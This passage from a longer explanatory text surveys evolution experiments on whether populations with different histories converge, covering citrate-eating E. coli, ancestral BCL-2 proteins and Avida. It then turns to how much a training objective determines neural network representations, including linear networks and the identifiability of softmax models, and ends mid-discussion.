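Leon and colleagues found that the potentiating mutations had a more complicated effect than making citrate use possible where it had been impossible before. They inserted an active copy of *citT* into 25 strains, including the ancestor and clones from many later dates, and had each one compete against an otherwise matching strain without it. The table shows the average effect on fitness along the lineage that eventually succeeded.

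| Clones tested | Effect of activating *citT* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor and early clones | +1.7% | 0.0% to +3.3% |
| Generations 10,000 to 20,000 | −5.4% | −7.2% to −3.6% |
| Generations 25,000 to 27,000 | +0.4% | −1.3% to +2.0% |
| From generation 29,000 | +2.4% | +1.4% to +3.4% |

Citrate use was probably slightly beneficial from the beginning, although the evidence for the ancestor is weak. At that stage, mutations that improved growth on glucose were more beneficial and more common, so any early citrate users would have lost to competitors before acquiring the second mutation they needed. By generation 10,000, adaptation to glucose had made activating *citT* harmful. Further mutations removed the harm and eventually restored a small benefit of 2.4%. The population was improving much more slowly by then, so this was enough for the new citrate users to survive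 and improve.

The harm probably came from the exchange of citrate for succinate. Succinate is part of the cell's central metabolism, and adaptation to glucose had changed how material flows through it. Leon and colleagues suspect a mutation in *nadR*, a gene that limits production of the coenzyme NAD, because of what the gene is known to do and because the mutation occurred at about the time the trait became harmful. Later mutations helped the cells use acetate, a waste product of growth on glucose, and may have undone the harm. The evidence for one of these, in the gene *gltA*, is better than the evidence for *nadR*. When researchers removed this mutation from the earliest known citrate user, activating *citT* became highly harmful again.

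All 12 populations have mutations in *nadR*. If those mutations made citrate use harder to evolve, then a change that every population made in parallel helps explain why only one of them evolved to eat citrate. On a fitness landscape, the populations climbed the same slope and ended up separated from a much higher peak by a valley. Selection could not steer them toward that peak, because it acts only on existing differences in fitness.

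The dates in the two sets of experiments don't match exactly. The replays suggest that some potentiating change had occurred by generation 20,000, when the trait was still harmful in the main lineage. The population had split into three coexisting lineages by then, so clones from the same date could have differed in how likely they were to evolve the trait. The trait also re-evolved too rarely for the replays to identify each potentiating mutation.

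Other laboratories have obtained citrate-eating *E. coli* in eight weeks or less. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025), from a group that did one of those experiments, suggests that the trait's single appearance in Lenski's flasks gives a misleading impression of contingency. But the faster experiments starved the bacteria for days or weeks with citrate as a possible food. Leon and colleagues argue that any ability to use citrate would then help, whatever mutations the cell already had, because cells without it cannot grow. In Lenski's flasks, fresh glucose arrives daily, and a mutation that delays growth on it can put a cell at a disadvantage. The bacteria need the same two genes in both settings, but their history mattered a great deal in Lenski's flasks and apparently very little in the faster experiments. The disagreement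 is therefore more about how general a claim of contingency should be than about biology.

Once the bacteria could eat citrate, their environment changed. Turner, Blount and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, found that the citrate users released succinate and related compounds, which both they and the remaining glucose specialists evolved to eat. The flask went from one limiting food to at least five. The researchers still treated all 12 flasks identically, but selection in this flask no longer favoured the same traits as in the others.

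One success in 12 populations is too few to tell how rare the trait is. If each population had the same chance of evolving it, a 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 0.2% to 38%. The experiment's length also affects how repeatable evolution looks. If Lenski had stopped at 30,000 generations, after more than 13 years of work, all 12 populations would have seemed to be evolving in much the same way.

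### Other replays

A second replay from Lenski's experiment concerns two competing lineages in one population. Early on, the lineage that would later die out was fitter than the one that replaced it. Woods and colleagues, whose work Blount and colleagues review, revived four early clones and reran the competition. The less fit lineage prevailed because an interaction between mutations at two places in its genome made it more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations later.

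A virus's evolution can depend on earlier changes in another species. Phage lambda infects *E. coli* by attaching to a protein on the cell's surface, and in some laboratory populations it has evolved to use a different protein, OmpF. *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes* describes competitions between viruses from different stages of that change. Selection favoured the first mutation only when the virus infected the original bacteria, and the second only when it infected bacteria that had evolved resistance.

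Blount and colleagues looked for patterns across 51 evolution experiments on 17 species, from viruses to multicellular organisms. Thirty-five used parallel replays, five used analytic replays and 14 used historical difference designs, which start with populations that have different pasts (some experiments used more than one design). Populations in parallel replays generally evolved in the same direction, and they tended to be more alike in fitness than in traits or genes. In a few experiments, however, the same genes mutated but the traits differed, and in one, five populations of algae responded to extra carbon dioxide in two very different ways.

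This survey is good evidence that repeatability varies with the level of description. It doesn't show how often evolution repeats itself, because Blount and colleagues chose the studies for their variety and did not attempt a formal meta-analysis. The experiments also differ in what they measure. Most tested only a few traits in a few conditions, because measuring how an organism performs is slow, even though sequencing its genome is now cheap. They could therefore have missed differences in other traits or conditions.

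### Parallel evolution under starvation

Contingency and repeatability can also occur together. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* (Zion, Katz and Hershberg, 2024) follows five populations of *E. coli* that grew in rich broth in July 2015 and received no food afterwards. Most cells soon died. The survivors lived on the remains, and some continued to reproduce. The researchers sequenced 637 clones from 12 dates over the first six years.

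The populations changed in very similar ways. Excluding bacteria with unusually high mutation rates, about 88.5% of mutations fell in 265 loci (genes or other stretches of DNA) that had mutated in at least two populations. These loci make up only 5.7% of the genome. Some overlap is inevitable because the researchers selected loci that had mutated more than once, but chance would produce far less. More than 90% of the clones had a mutation in RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA, and it was often the same mutation. Bacteria with one particular polymerase mutation appeared early in all five populations and became undetectable in all of them by day 127.

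Zion and colleagues then looked for mutations that tended to occur in the same lineages. About a third of the repeatedly mutated loci (91 of 268) were linked to at least one other. In most of the strongest pairs, one mutation always came first. For example, mutations in two genes involved in fatty acid metabolism appeared only after a mutation in *fadR*, a gene that controls this metabolism. This is because the combination lets the bacteria eat butyrate, a compound that *E. coli* produces but normally cannot use, as the group had shown in earlier work.

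Suppose mutation B helps only cells that already have mutation A. If A arises early in every population, B will probably follow in every population, and the outcome will be predictable even though it depends on history. If A arises in only one population out of 12, B will be rare. The starvation experiment is closer to the first situation and the citrate trait to the second. In practice, therefore, evolution can show plenty of causal dependence, which is one of Beatty's two versions of contingency, and little unpredictability, which is the other.

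The evidence for parallelism is stronger than the evidence for contingency. Nobody has tested most of the linked pairs by adding or removing the mutations, so they remain statistical associations. Some could arise because conditions changed in the same order in every flask, although Zion and colleagues point out that this would not explain why a mutation follows one early change and never another. Their method also detects only combinations that occur at least twice, so it would have missed something like the citrate trait.

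Even the strong parallelism may apply only to this setup. Other laboratories have starved *E. coli* for long periods without seeing the RNA polymerase mutations. Those experiments used different strains, broths and containers, and Zion's group found that changing only the volume of broth altered which genes mutated repeatedly. The genetic solution to surviving without food therefore depended on details that most descriptions of that objective would leave out.

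### Flasks and natural history

Evolution is more likely to repeat itself under laboratory conditions. Lenski's flasks have a stable temperature and a regular food supply, with no predators or migrants. His populations are also large, so a useful mutation is less likely to disappear by chance. Small groups of animals stranded on separate islands might therefore evolve less alike than his populations of millions of bacteria. *E. coli* also has no embryo, so we can learn little from these experiments about the developmental constraints that are central to the arguments over eyes and lizards.

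The experiment also covers a short span of evolution. At 25 years per generation, 82,500 human generations would take about two million years, while the ancestors of crows and apes separated more than 300 million years ago. Over longer periods, evolution could look more repeatable if the other 11 populations also evolve the ability to use citrate, or less repeatable if small genetic differences keep accumulating and rule out more adaptations.

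The populations also began with the same genes in the same order, so the same useful mutations were available to each. Starting each one from a single cell may not matter much by itself. *Experimental test of the contributions of initial variation and new mutations* (Izutsu and Lenski, 2022) compared 72 populations that began with different amounts of genetic variation and found no difference in average fitness between the groups after 500 or 2,000 generations. But all the bacteria in that test were close relatives. Some of the similarity between Lenski's populations must come from shared ancestry, and a parallel replay cannot measure how much because it gives every population the same ancestor.

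## Does a different past lead evolution to a different end?

Lenski's flasks all began with the same bacteria. A *historical difference experiment* instead takes populations that have already diverged and puts them in the same environment. If they become more alike, the added similarity can't be left over from a common ancestor. This is the closest biological test of whether one objective makes unlike systems converge, because the populations face the same conditions and differ only in their starting points.

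In the first phase of the experiment, populations acquire different histories, and in the second they evolve in the same environment. Blount and colleagues describe three ways to arrange the first phase. Researchers can keep identical populations in identical conditions, so that they diverge only by chance, or put them in different environments. They can also collect microbes from the wild, which have been diverging for much longer than any experiment has run.

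### From glucose to maltose

In 1995, Travisano and colleagues published the first experiment of this kind to measure the effect of history explicitly. They took one clone from each of Lenski's 12 populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and founded three new populations from each clone. These 36 populations evolved for 1,000 generations in the same broth, with the sugar maltose in place of glucose. At the start, the clones' fitness on maltose varied greatly because of their separate histories. By the end, most of that variation had disappeared. Smith, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, describe the variation as reduced but not erased.

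Travisano and colleagues divided the outcome into adaptation, chance and history. *Adaptation* is the change in the average across all the populations. *Chance* is the variation among populations with the same founder, since they had identical starting points and conditions. *History* is the variation among the founders' groups, after allowing for chance. Suppose three clones found three populations each, with these invented results, measured relative to a common ancestor:

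| Founder | Fitness at start | Fitness at end | Cell size at start | Cell size at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1.15, 1.18, 1.21 | 0.80 | 0.77, 0.80, 0.83 |
| B | 0.90 | 1.17, 1.20, 1.23 | 1.00 | 0.97, 1.00, 1.03 |
| C | 1.10 | 1.19, 1.22, 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.17, 1.20, 1.23 |

Average fitness rises from 0.90 to 1.20, so adaptation contributes 0.30. Fitness among populations with the same founder has a standard deviation of 0.03, which is the contribution of chance. The three group averages (1.18, 1.20 and 1.22) have a standard deviation of 0.02, but part of that is also chance, because each average comes from only three populations. Subtracting that part leaves √(0.02² − 0.03²/3), or 0.01, for history. The founders' fitness had a standard deviation of 0.20, so selection has removed nearly all the effect of history. Average cell size, by contrast, does not change, and the contribution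 of history to it stays at about 0.20.

The real experiment also compared fitness with cell size, which selection did not act on directly. *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms* (Bundy, Ofria and Lenski, 2021) reviews later experiments of similar design with yeast, algae, bacteria and a parasite. Adaptation usually had the largest effect on fitness and closely related traits, while chance and history mattered more for traits under little or no selection. This suggests that a shared objective makes populations alike mainly in the traits that affect how well they meet it.

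Convergence requires the contribution of history to shrink, so a large contribution from adaptation is not enough to show it. If every population in the example had gained exactly 0.30 in fitness, the contribution of adaptation would still be 0.30, but the founders' groups would be as far apart as before.

### Fitness and genes after different pasts

Viruses can converge in their effects on a host without converging in their genes. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* (Bedhomme, Lafforgue and Elena, 2013) describes an experiment on 60 lineages of tobacco etch virus with six different histories. Some had passed through 15 plants of one species, and others had alternated between species. All 60 then went through 15 more rounds of infection in tobacco. The researchers measured how often each lineage infected plants and how much it stunted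 them, before and after those rounds. A lineage's earlier measurements did not predict its later ones, except for infectivity in one of the four host species.

The viruses' genomes kept much more of their history. Of 94 mutations from the first phase, 68 were still present at the end of the second. The lineages also acquired 113 new mutations, only ten of which occurred more than once, so their genomes diverged further while they adapted to the same plant. More than half of the new mutations left the virus's proteins unchanged, so some of this divergence may not have affected the virus.

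The test was also fairly easy to pass, because the lineages were closely related and were returning to tobacco, a host to which the original virus was probably already adapted. The final genomes differed from the original by fewer than three mutations on average.

An experiment on bacteria with more dissimilar pasts had a similar result. *Tell Me Where You've Been and I'll Tell You How You'll Evolve* (Fumasoni, 2020) reviews work by Kempher and colleagues on *Desulfovibrio vulgaris*. Some populations had adapted to high salt, some had evolved in the standard medium and some had no earlier laboratory evolution. At high temperature, all three groups reached similar fitness, but their different histories had led to different genetic solutions. Only three genes mutated in at least one population from every group. The gene *hspC*, which codes for a protein that helps cells cope with heat, mutated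 in all six populations from the standard medium and in none of the others.

In *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*, Plucain, Suau and colleagues (2016) found nearly the reverse. They grew 16 populations of *E. coli* for 1,000 generations on acetate, glycerol, gluconate or glucose, four on each, then moved them all to one new environment for another 1,000. Populations from acetate, glycerol and gluconate began the second phase with similar fitness, but those from acetate ended it much fitter, so starting fitness cannot fully explain the effect of history. That effect also depended on the trait. During the second phase, the maximum growth rates of populations from acetate and glucose caught up with those of populations from glycerol.

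Plucain and colleagues detected no effect of history on which genes mutated in the second phase. This is weak evidence of genetic convergence, because the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. They sequenced one clone per population and found only 31 new mutations, with none in some clones. Only four genes and one operon (a group of genes that the cell switches on together) mutated in more than one clone.

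In another experiment, history affected both fitness and genes. Batarseh, Batarseh and colleagues (2023), in *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress*, used bacteria that had adapted to 42.2 °C, near the upper limit for the species. Most had adapted through a mutation in either *rpoB* or *rho*, two genes involved in copying DNA into RNA, but seldom through both. They chose five clones of each type, then grew six populations from each clone and 12 from the original ancestor for 1,000 generations at 19 °C, near the lower limit.

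The *rpoB* and *rho* founders had evolved under the same objective at 42.2 °C, but their different solutions affected how their descendants evolved at 19 °C. Populations from *rho* founders ended 6.4% fitter than the original ancestor on average, compared with 1.0% for those from *rpoB* founders. Part of that gap existed at the start, but a difference remained after the researchers accounted for the founders' fitness. Seven of the 72 populations died out, and six of those descended from just two *rpoB* founders. Batarseh and colleagues also report that bacteria with different histories adapted through different sets of genes.

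In these experiments, the more common result was that fitness converged and genes did not, but Plucain and Batarseh both found that history affected fitness. Fumasoni suggests that the outcome may depend on how far the populations have diverged and on whether the new environment selects for changes in the same genes as the old one. Even a mild earlier pressure could alter a gene that the population later needs to adapt.

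### Replaying the evolution of ancient proteins

Experiments on proteins can start from much more distant relatives. Biologists can compare a protein's sequence across living species, work out its family tree and infer the sequences of its extinct ancestors. They can then make those ancestral proteins in the laboratory. The inferred sequences are uncertain, but researchers can check whether plausible alternatives behave the same way.

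In *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, Xie, Pu and colleagues (2021) applied this method to the BCL-2 family, which helps control when animal cells die. The human members MCL-1 and BCL-2 are alike at only about 20% of their amino acid positions. MCL-1 binds strongly to two partner proteins, BID and NOXA, while BCL-2 binds only BID. The ancestral protein bound both, and the lineage leading to BCL-2 lost the ability to bind NOXA early in animal evolution.

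The researchers began with the two human proteins and four reconstructed ancestors. Three of the six bound both BID and NOXA, and the researchers selected these to lose NOXA binding. The other three bound only BID, and they selected these to gain NOXA binding. They put each protein's gene into a virus that infects bacteria. The virus could produce infectious offspring only if its protein bound the required partner, and binding an unwanted partner made most of the offspring non-infectious. Each protein evolved in four separate runs, each lasting four days, or roughly 100 rounds of viral reproduction.

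All 24 runs produced the binding pattern that the researchers selected for, but the runs shared few amino-acid changes. Across the runs, 100 changes reached more than 5% of a population, and 73 of them did so in only one run. Pairs of runs from the same protein differed in 78% of their changes on average, compared with 92% for pairs that started from different proteins under the same selection. Only one change appeared in every run under either kind of selection, and it had no detectable effect on binding. None of the runs selected to lose NOXA binding repeated any of the changes from the period when the natural protein lost it.

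Xie and colleagues separated chance from contingency by measuring genetic variance, the probability that two randomly chosen variants differ. Chance made variance about 30% higher among runs from the same protein than within a single run. Contingency, the effect of starting from different proteins, raised it by a further 80% on average, to about 2.4 times the variance within a run. The effect of chance did not depend on how distantly related the starting proteins were, but the effect of contingency grew with distance, reaching about three times the effect of chance for the most distant pair.

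The paper's title is therefore right about sequences but not about function, which selection acted on. Every run reached its target function, even from starting points separated by hundreds of millions of years of animal evolution.

Even when proteins had the same binding pattern, differences in their sequences could still affect what they could evolve to do when the objective changed. The researchers selected for proteins that bound NOXA but not BID, a combination that never arose in the family's history. Human MCL-1 evolved it readily, but two evolved versions of BCL-2 died out under the new selection, even though they had already acquired the same binding pattern as MCL-1. These versions could still evolve to lose NOXA binding while keeping BID binding, so they had not lost the ability to evolve in general.

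### Why earlier changes matter

*Epistasis* means that a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present. If two mutations each raise fitness by 10% and do not interact, together they should raise it by 21% (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21), and any other result is epistasis. Epistasis can even reverse a mutation's effect, as in the matched-pair landscape, where the same change to one gene helps or harms depending on the state of the other. Populations with different pasts therefore have different useful mutations available, even in the same environment.

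Xie and colleagues directly tested whether epistasis caused the contingency in their experiment. For each starting protein, they identified a set of mutations that produced the new binding pattern and put that set into the other proteins that had faced the same selection. Eleven of the 12 transfers failed. Some damaged binding to BID, and others did not produce the intended change in NOXA binding. The one successful transfer was between the two most similar proteins, and the reverse transfer failed.

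Epistasis also makes runs that start from the same protein differ. When human MCL-1 evolved to lose NOXA binding, the same mutation appeared in all four runs. It worked only alongside other mutations, which varied from run to run and did not reduce NOXA binding on their own. Several sets of these other mutations could enable it, and chance determined which set each population acquired.

Some epistasis helps populations converge in fitness. Many experiments have found *diminishing returns*, where beneficial mutations help less in organisms that are already fit. Less fit populations therefore tend to catch up, whichever genes they use. Under the *global epistasis* hypothesis, a mutation's effect depends only on the fitness of the organism in which it occurs. Batarseh and colleagues cite a yeast experiment in which history accounted for about half of the variation in fitness, mostly because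 less fit founders improved faster, but had no detectable influence on the later genetic changes.

Other interactions depend on the particular genes involved, so knowing a population's fitness isn't always enough to predict how much it will improve. In the temperature experiment, less fit *rpoB* founders tended to improve more, as global epistasis predicts, but less fit *rho* founders tended to improve less. The failed protein transfers are stronger evidence of specific interactions, because the researchers moved the mutations themselves from one protein to another.

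### Digital organisms with exact histories

With digital organisms, researchers can vary the length of a population's history while keeping everything else constant, which is rarely possible with living populations. Digital organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves with random errors and compete for space in a virtual world. Bundy and colleagues used a system called Avida, in which a program runs faster, and so reproduces sooner, if it can perform certain logic functions on the numbers it receives.

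Ten populations evolved from one ancestor in a world that rewarded 38 functions. The researchers copied the most common program from each population after 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 units of Avida time. The longest of these periods covered about 66,000 generations. Each of the 30 programs then founded ten populations in each of two new worlds, and these 600 populations evolved for another 100,000 units. One world rewarded the original 38 functions and 38 new ones, while the other rewarded only the new ones.

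The effect of a long history depended on whether the old functions still earned rewards. When they did, adaptation contributed several times as much as history to final fitness after the shortest history, but history contributed as much as adaptation or slightly more after the longest. When only new functions earned rewards, adaptation contributed more than history even after the longest history, which was five times as long as the second phase. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, Wagenaar and Adami had found a similar pattern: history mattered less when the old and new environments were dissimilar.

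The likely explanation for this result is that populations in the overlapping world kept the advantages they already had. Those advantages varied more after a long history, and fewer rewarded functions were left to discover. Much of the effect of history was therefore a difference in head start, which doesn't show that the populations had become unable to adapt.

Strong adaptation did not always make the populations converge. In the overlapping world, after the shortest history, all 100 populations became fitter, but the variation due to history was larger at the end than the variation among their founders had been at the start. The programs' genome length, which was under little selection, depended mostly on history and chance in both worlds.

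Avida's populations are small, with at most 3,600 programs, and its mutation rates per site are much higher than those of bacteria. Bundy and colleagues present it as a way to test general ideas about evolution, not as a simulation of living organisms. Its results show that a longer history can have a larger effect, but we can't use them to estimate how long a history would need to be to have that effect in bacteria or animals.

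### Does convergence weaken with distance?

Travisano and colleagues suspected that, given enough time, history could leave differences too deep for even strong selection to erase. Blount and colleagues similarly concluded from their survey of experiments that selection seems less able to produce convergence when populations have been diverging for longer and in more distinct environments. They call the experimental support tentative, and most of the experiments compared populations that had separated only recently.

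The evidence is strongest for genetic sequences. In the protein experiment, the effect of contingency grew with the distance between starting points, and transferring mutations showed why. But the experiment used only six starting proteins, each in more than one comparison, so the exact rate of increase is uncertain. In Avida, history's contribution to fitness also grew with the length of the first phase in both worlds, although all the populations came from the same ten lineages.

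Smith and colleagues tested whether the pattern for fitness holds in living bacteria. They chose four wild strains of *E. coli*, some of which shared only 57% of their genes, and made three variants of each by adding a single mutation. The wild strains represented deep history and the added mutations shallow history. They started 192 populations from these 16 founders and let each evolve on one of four foods for 2,000 generations.

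Deep history strongly affected final fitness, and on two of the foods it contributed more than adaptation did. Much of this effect again came from the strains' starting fitness, which differed greatly. Deep history had less effect on how much each population improved, though the effect was still significant on three of the foods. On two foods, the single added mutations accounted for about as much variation in improvement as the differences between wild strains did, so even populations that are almost identical can respond differently to the same selection.

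More closely related strains did not reliably improve by similar amounts either. Smith and colleagues ran 48 tests for this pattern and found it in three, about as many as expected by chance. With only four wild strains, each test had little power and could have missed a real pattern. But their experiment does suggest one way convergence could weaken as strains become more distantly related. Among versions of the same strain, the fitter ones improved less in 15 of 16 comparisons, which would help the others catch up. Across the different wild strains, the fitter ones did not consistently improve less.

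Distance alone is also a poor guide in some other cases. Blount and colleagues describe two closely related viruses, separated by a few mutations, that differed sharply in how much further they could adapt. According to Bedhomme and colleagues, one was still climbing a fitness peak while the other was already at the top of a lower one.

There is strong evidence that more distantly related organisms converge less in the genetic route they take to an adaptation, but only modest evidence that they converge less in fitness itself. The experiments also cover a limited range of differences. Smith's wild strains all belong to one species, and the BCL-2 proteins, though very distantly related, are single molecules with much the same structure. Comparisons between whole organisms that differ more, such as woodpeckers and aye-ayes, come from natural history, where their environments differed as well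 as their ancestry.

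## Does one objective have one solution?

Evolution experiments can only sample the ways of meeting an objective. But for some small neural networks, mathematicians can describe the whole set of solutions and so work out how much of a network's internal structure the objective determines.

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, in which each unit simply adds up its weighted inputs. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of weights, *W*₁, to produce the hidden activity, and the second multiplies that activity by *W*₂ to produce the output. The objective is to return the input unchanged. A perfect network therefore needs *W*₂*W*₁ = *I*, where *I* is the identity matrix, which has no effect on whatever it multiplies. Here are two solutions, with each matrix written row by row:

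| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| ***W*₁** | [1, 0], [0, 1] | [1, 1], [0, 1] |
| ***W*₂** | [1, 0], [0, 1] | [1, −1], [0, 1] |
| **Hidden code for input (1, 0)** | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| **Hidden code for input (0, 1)** | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| **Cosine between the codes** | 0 | 0.71 |
| **Sum of squared weights** | 4 | 6 |

Both networks return every input exactly, so nobody could tell them apart by their behaviour. But the two hidden codes are at right angles in network A and 45 degrees apart in network B. Any invertible *W*₁ works if *W*₂ is its inverse, so there are infinitely many other solutions.

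Many training methods penalise large weights, which here would favour network A. No solution has a sum of squared weights below 4. An invertible *W*₁ stretches its input by factors *s*₁ and *s*₂ along two perpendicular directions, and *W*₂ has to undo the stretching, so the sum is *s*₁² + 1/*s*₁² + *s*₂² + 1/*s*₂². Each factor contributes at least 2, and exactly 2 only when it equals 1. The solutions with the smallest sum therefore rotate or reflect the input without stretching it, which keeps the two codes at right angles. The penalty thus determines how similar the hidden codes are, though it doesn't determine the weights themselves.

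### Four classes of solution

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, extend this analysis to any two-layer linear network that learns by minimising squared error, provided that its hidden layer is not too narrow. They describe every set of weights that reaches the lowest possible training error and pick out four classes:

| Class | What it minimises besides training error | Does the training data fix the hidden similarities? |
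|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares | Size of the overall map, *W*₂*W*₁ | No |
| Minimum representation-norm | Hidden activity plus second-layer weights | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | Weights in both layers | Yes |

The network that copies its input has only two distinct classes of solutions. All its solutions have the same overall map, so they are all least-squares solutions. The two minimum-norm classes are also the same because the network's inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong.

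General solutions have so much freedom because the second layer can compensate for almost anything the first layer does. The first layer can stretch or skew the information the task needs, as long as it doesn't lose any. It can also pass on information the task doesn't need, if the second layer can remove it. A least-squares solution has to ignore input directions that never appeared in training, but this doesn't further limit its hidden codes for the training data.

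Braun and colleagues showed how far this freedom goes using a task in which a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. They found a perfect solution whose hidden codes, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. The similarities between pairs of codes were highly structured, but that structure was unrelated to the hierarchy.

The minimum-norm classes remove this freedom by dividing the scaling evenly between the layers. Any linear map consists of separate channels, each of which scales one input direction and sends it to one output direction. Suppose a channel has to multiply by 9. If each layer multiplies by 3, the squared weights add up to 18, while multiplying by 1 and then by 9 gives 82. Once every channel is divided evenly, the hidden activity can only be rotated or reflected, which leaves the pairwise similarities unchanged.

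But the two minimum-norm classes usually determine different similarities. In the hierarchy task, minimising hidden activity produced similarities that followed the hierarchy, while minimising the weights produced similarities that reflected both the hierarchy and the patterns in the inputs. Two networks could therefore compute the same function and still have different similarity tables, each uniquely determined, because their training penalised different quantities.

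Networks can also compute different functions from the same hidden codes. For example, swapping the two outputs of network A's second layer would change its function but not its hidden codes. In simulations, Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's hidden activity from another's. Prediction quality depended mainly on which classes the two solutions belonged to, and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function.

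### Which kinds of robustness constrain the hidden layer

If the objective constrains the hidden layer so little, some other pressure might explain why trained networks often have hidden codes that reflect their task. Braun and colleagues consider good performance on new data, tolerance of noisy inputs and tolerance of noisy weights, and find that only tolerance of noisy weights constrains the hidden similarities.

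Performance on new data and tolerance of input noise both depend on the overall map, *W*₂*W*₁, not on how the two layers divide it. Input noise increases the expected error in proportion to the squared size of that map. If we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each input of networks A and B, the average squared error is 0.02 for both, because both pass the noise through unchanged. A network can therefore generalise well and tolerate noisy inputs even when its hidden codes are arranged in the shape of an elephant.

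Noise in the weights affects each layer separately. The second layer multiplies any error from the first, and the effect of errors in the second layer's weights grows with the hidden activity. With noise of variance *σ*² in every weight, the average squared error over the two basic inputs is *σ*² times the sum of the squared weights, plus 4*σ*⁴. For a standard deviation of 0.1, that is 0.0404 for network A and 0.0604 for network B. In general, with suitably scaled noise, the most robust networks are in the minimum representation-norm class, so their hidden similarities have to reflect the task.

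Braun and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why brains and artificial networks sometimes have similar representations, since connections between neurons also fluctuate. That is plausible, but the theorem covers only learning systems pushed towards robust weights. That pressure is effectively a second objective, because two networks with the same error on the original task are no longer equally good if one is more robust.

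No complete description of the solutions is available for nonlinear networks, even two-layer ones, but they have the same freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered its weights until its hidden activity for 1,024 of the images resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted label for any training image.

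They also changed a nonlinear network without altering its output on the training data at all, such as by duplicating a hidden unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. Duplicating units, adding unused ones or rescaling weights did not make the networks more sensitive to noisy inputs, but their accuracy fell faster when the weights were noisy. This agrees with the linear theory, although they tested only a few kinds of change to one small type of network.

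### When equal outputs fix the representation

A theorem about classifiers and language models seems to point the other way. It concerns models that end in a *softmax*, a formula that turns scores into probabilities. Such a model converts an input *x* into a list of *M* numbers, the *embedding* **f**(*x*), and has a vector **g**(*y*) of the same length, the *unembedding*, for each possible label *y*. The score for a label, called its *logit*, is the product **f**(*x*)·**g**(*y*), and the probability of the label is

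*p*(*y* | *x*) = exp(**f**(*x*)·**g**(*y*)) / Σ exp(**f**(*x*)·**g**(*y*′)),

where the sum runs over all labels *y*′. In a language model, *x* is the text so far and the labels are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). The layers that compute the embedding can have any architecture.

The theorem requires a *diversity condition*. The differences **g**₀(*y*) = **g**(*y*) − **g**(*y*₀) between the vectors of the other labels and that of a reference label *y*₀ must span all *M* dimensions, and so must the corresponding differences between embeddings. For the label differences to do so, there must be more labels than dimensions. GPT-2, an early language model, has about 50,000 tokens and embeddings of at most a few thousand numbers, so it easily has enough labels.

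Suppose two models have embeddings of the same length, at least one of them meets the diversity condition, and both give every label the same probability for every input. Then there is an invertible matrix *A* such that

**f**(*x*) = *A***f**′(*x*) and **g**₀(*y*) = (*A*⁻¹)ᵀ**g**₀′(*y*)

for all inputs and labels, where the primes mark the second model. This property is called *linear identifiability*. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, give a version of the proof that combines three earlier ones.

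The proof starts by comparing each label's probability with that of the reference label. The sum in the softmax formula cancels, which leaves

log [*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*(*y*₀ | *x*)] = **f**(*x*)·**g**₀(*y*).

The two models have equal probabilities, so **f**(*x*)·**g**₀(*y*) = **f**′(*x*)·**g**₀′(*y*). Choose *M* labels whose difference vectors are independent in the first model, and make those vectors the columns of a matrix *L*. Let *L*′ be the matrix of the second model's difference vectors for the same labels. The *M* equations combine into *Lᵀ***f**(*x*) = *L*′*ᵀ***f**′(*x*). The diversity condition makes *L* invertible, so **f**(*x*) = *A***f**′(*x*), where *A* = (*Lᵀ*)⁻¹*L*′*ᵀ*. *A* must be invertible, because otherwise the first model's embeddings could not span all *M* dimensions. Substituting *A***f**′(*x*) for **f**(*x*) in the first equation gives the relation between the unembeddings.

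This is consistent with the results for linear networks. Network B's hidden codes are an invertible linear transformation of network A's, so the two representations are equivalent in the sense used by this theorem. Such a transformation preserves whatever a linear probe can read from the embedding, but it can change angles and distances, as it did when the cosine went from 0 to 0.71. Whether equal outputs imply equal representations therefore depends partly on whether differences in angle and distance count.

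The diversity condition also rules out some of the freedom that Braun and colleagues found, where hidden layers can carry information that never affects the output. In a diverse softmax model, any change to the embedding changes the probability of some label. But the theorem covers only the last layer before the output. Whether a similar result holds for earlier layers is an open problem.

### Why nearly equal outputs are not enough

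Separately trained networks almost never have exactly equal output probabilities, so the theorem is useful in practice only if it also holds approximately. The usual measure of closeness between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ *p*(*y*) log [*p*(*y*) / *p*′(*y*)], which is zero only when they are identical. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, equals the KL divergence between the data and the model plus a constant, so minimising one minimises the other.

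KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely labels. Suppose one model labels a photograph of a cat as cat with probability 99.9%, dog with 0.09% and truck with 0.01%, while another swaps the probabilities of dog and truck. The KL divergence is only about 0.002, even though the models differ on whether the cat is more like a dog or a truck. The log ratio of dog to truck is +2.2 in the first model and −2.2 in the second, and the identifiability proof works by equating such ratios.

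Nielsen and colleagues used this weakness to construct a general counterexample. The labels' vectors can be pictured as arrows of equal length, *ρ*, pointing in different directions from the centre of a circle. Each input's embedding is closest in direction to the arrow for its correct label. To build a second model, the researchers permute the arrows among the labels and move each label's cluster of embeddings with its arrow, so that every embedding keeps the same angle to the arrow. Each input still has the same most likely label, but the clusters have different neighbours. With a suitable permutation, no linear transformation can turn one arrangement into the other, because different clusters have rotated by different amounts.

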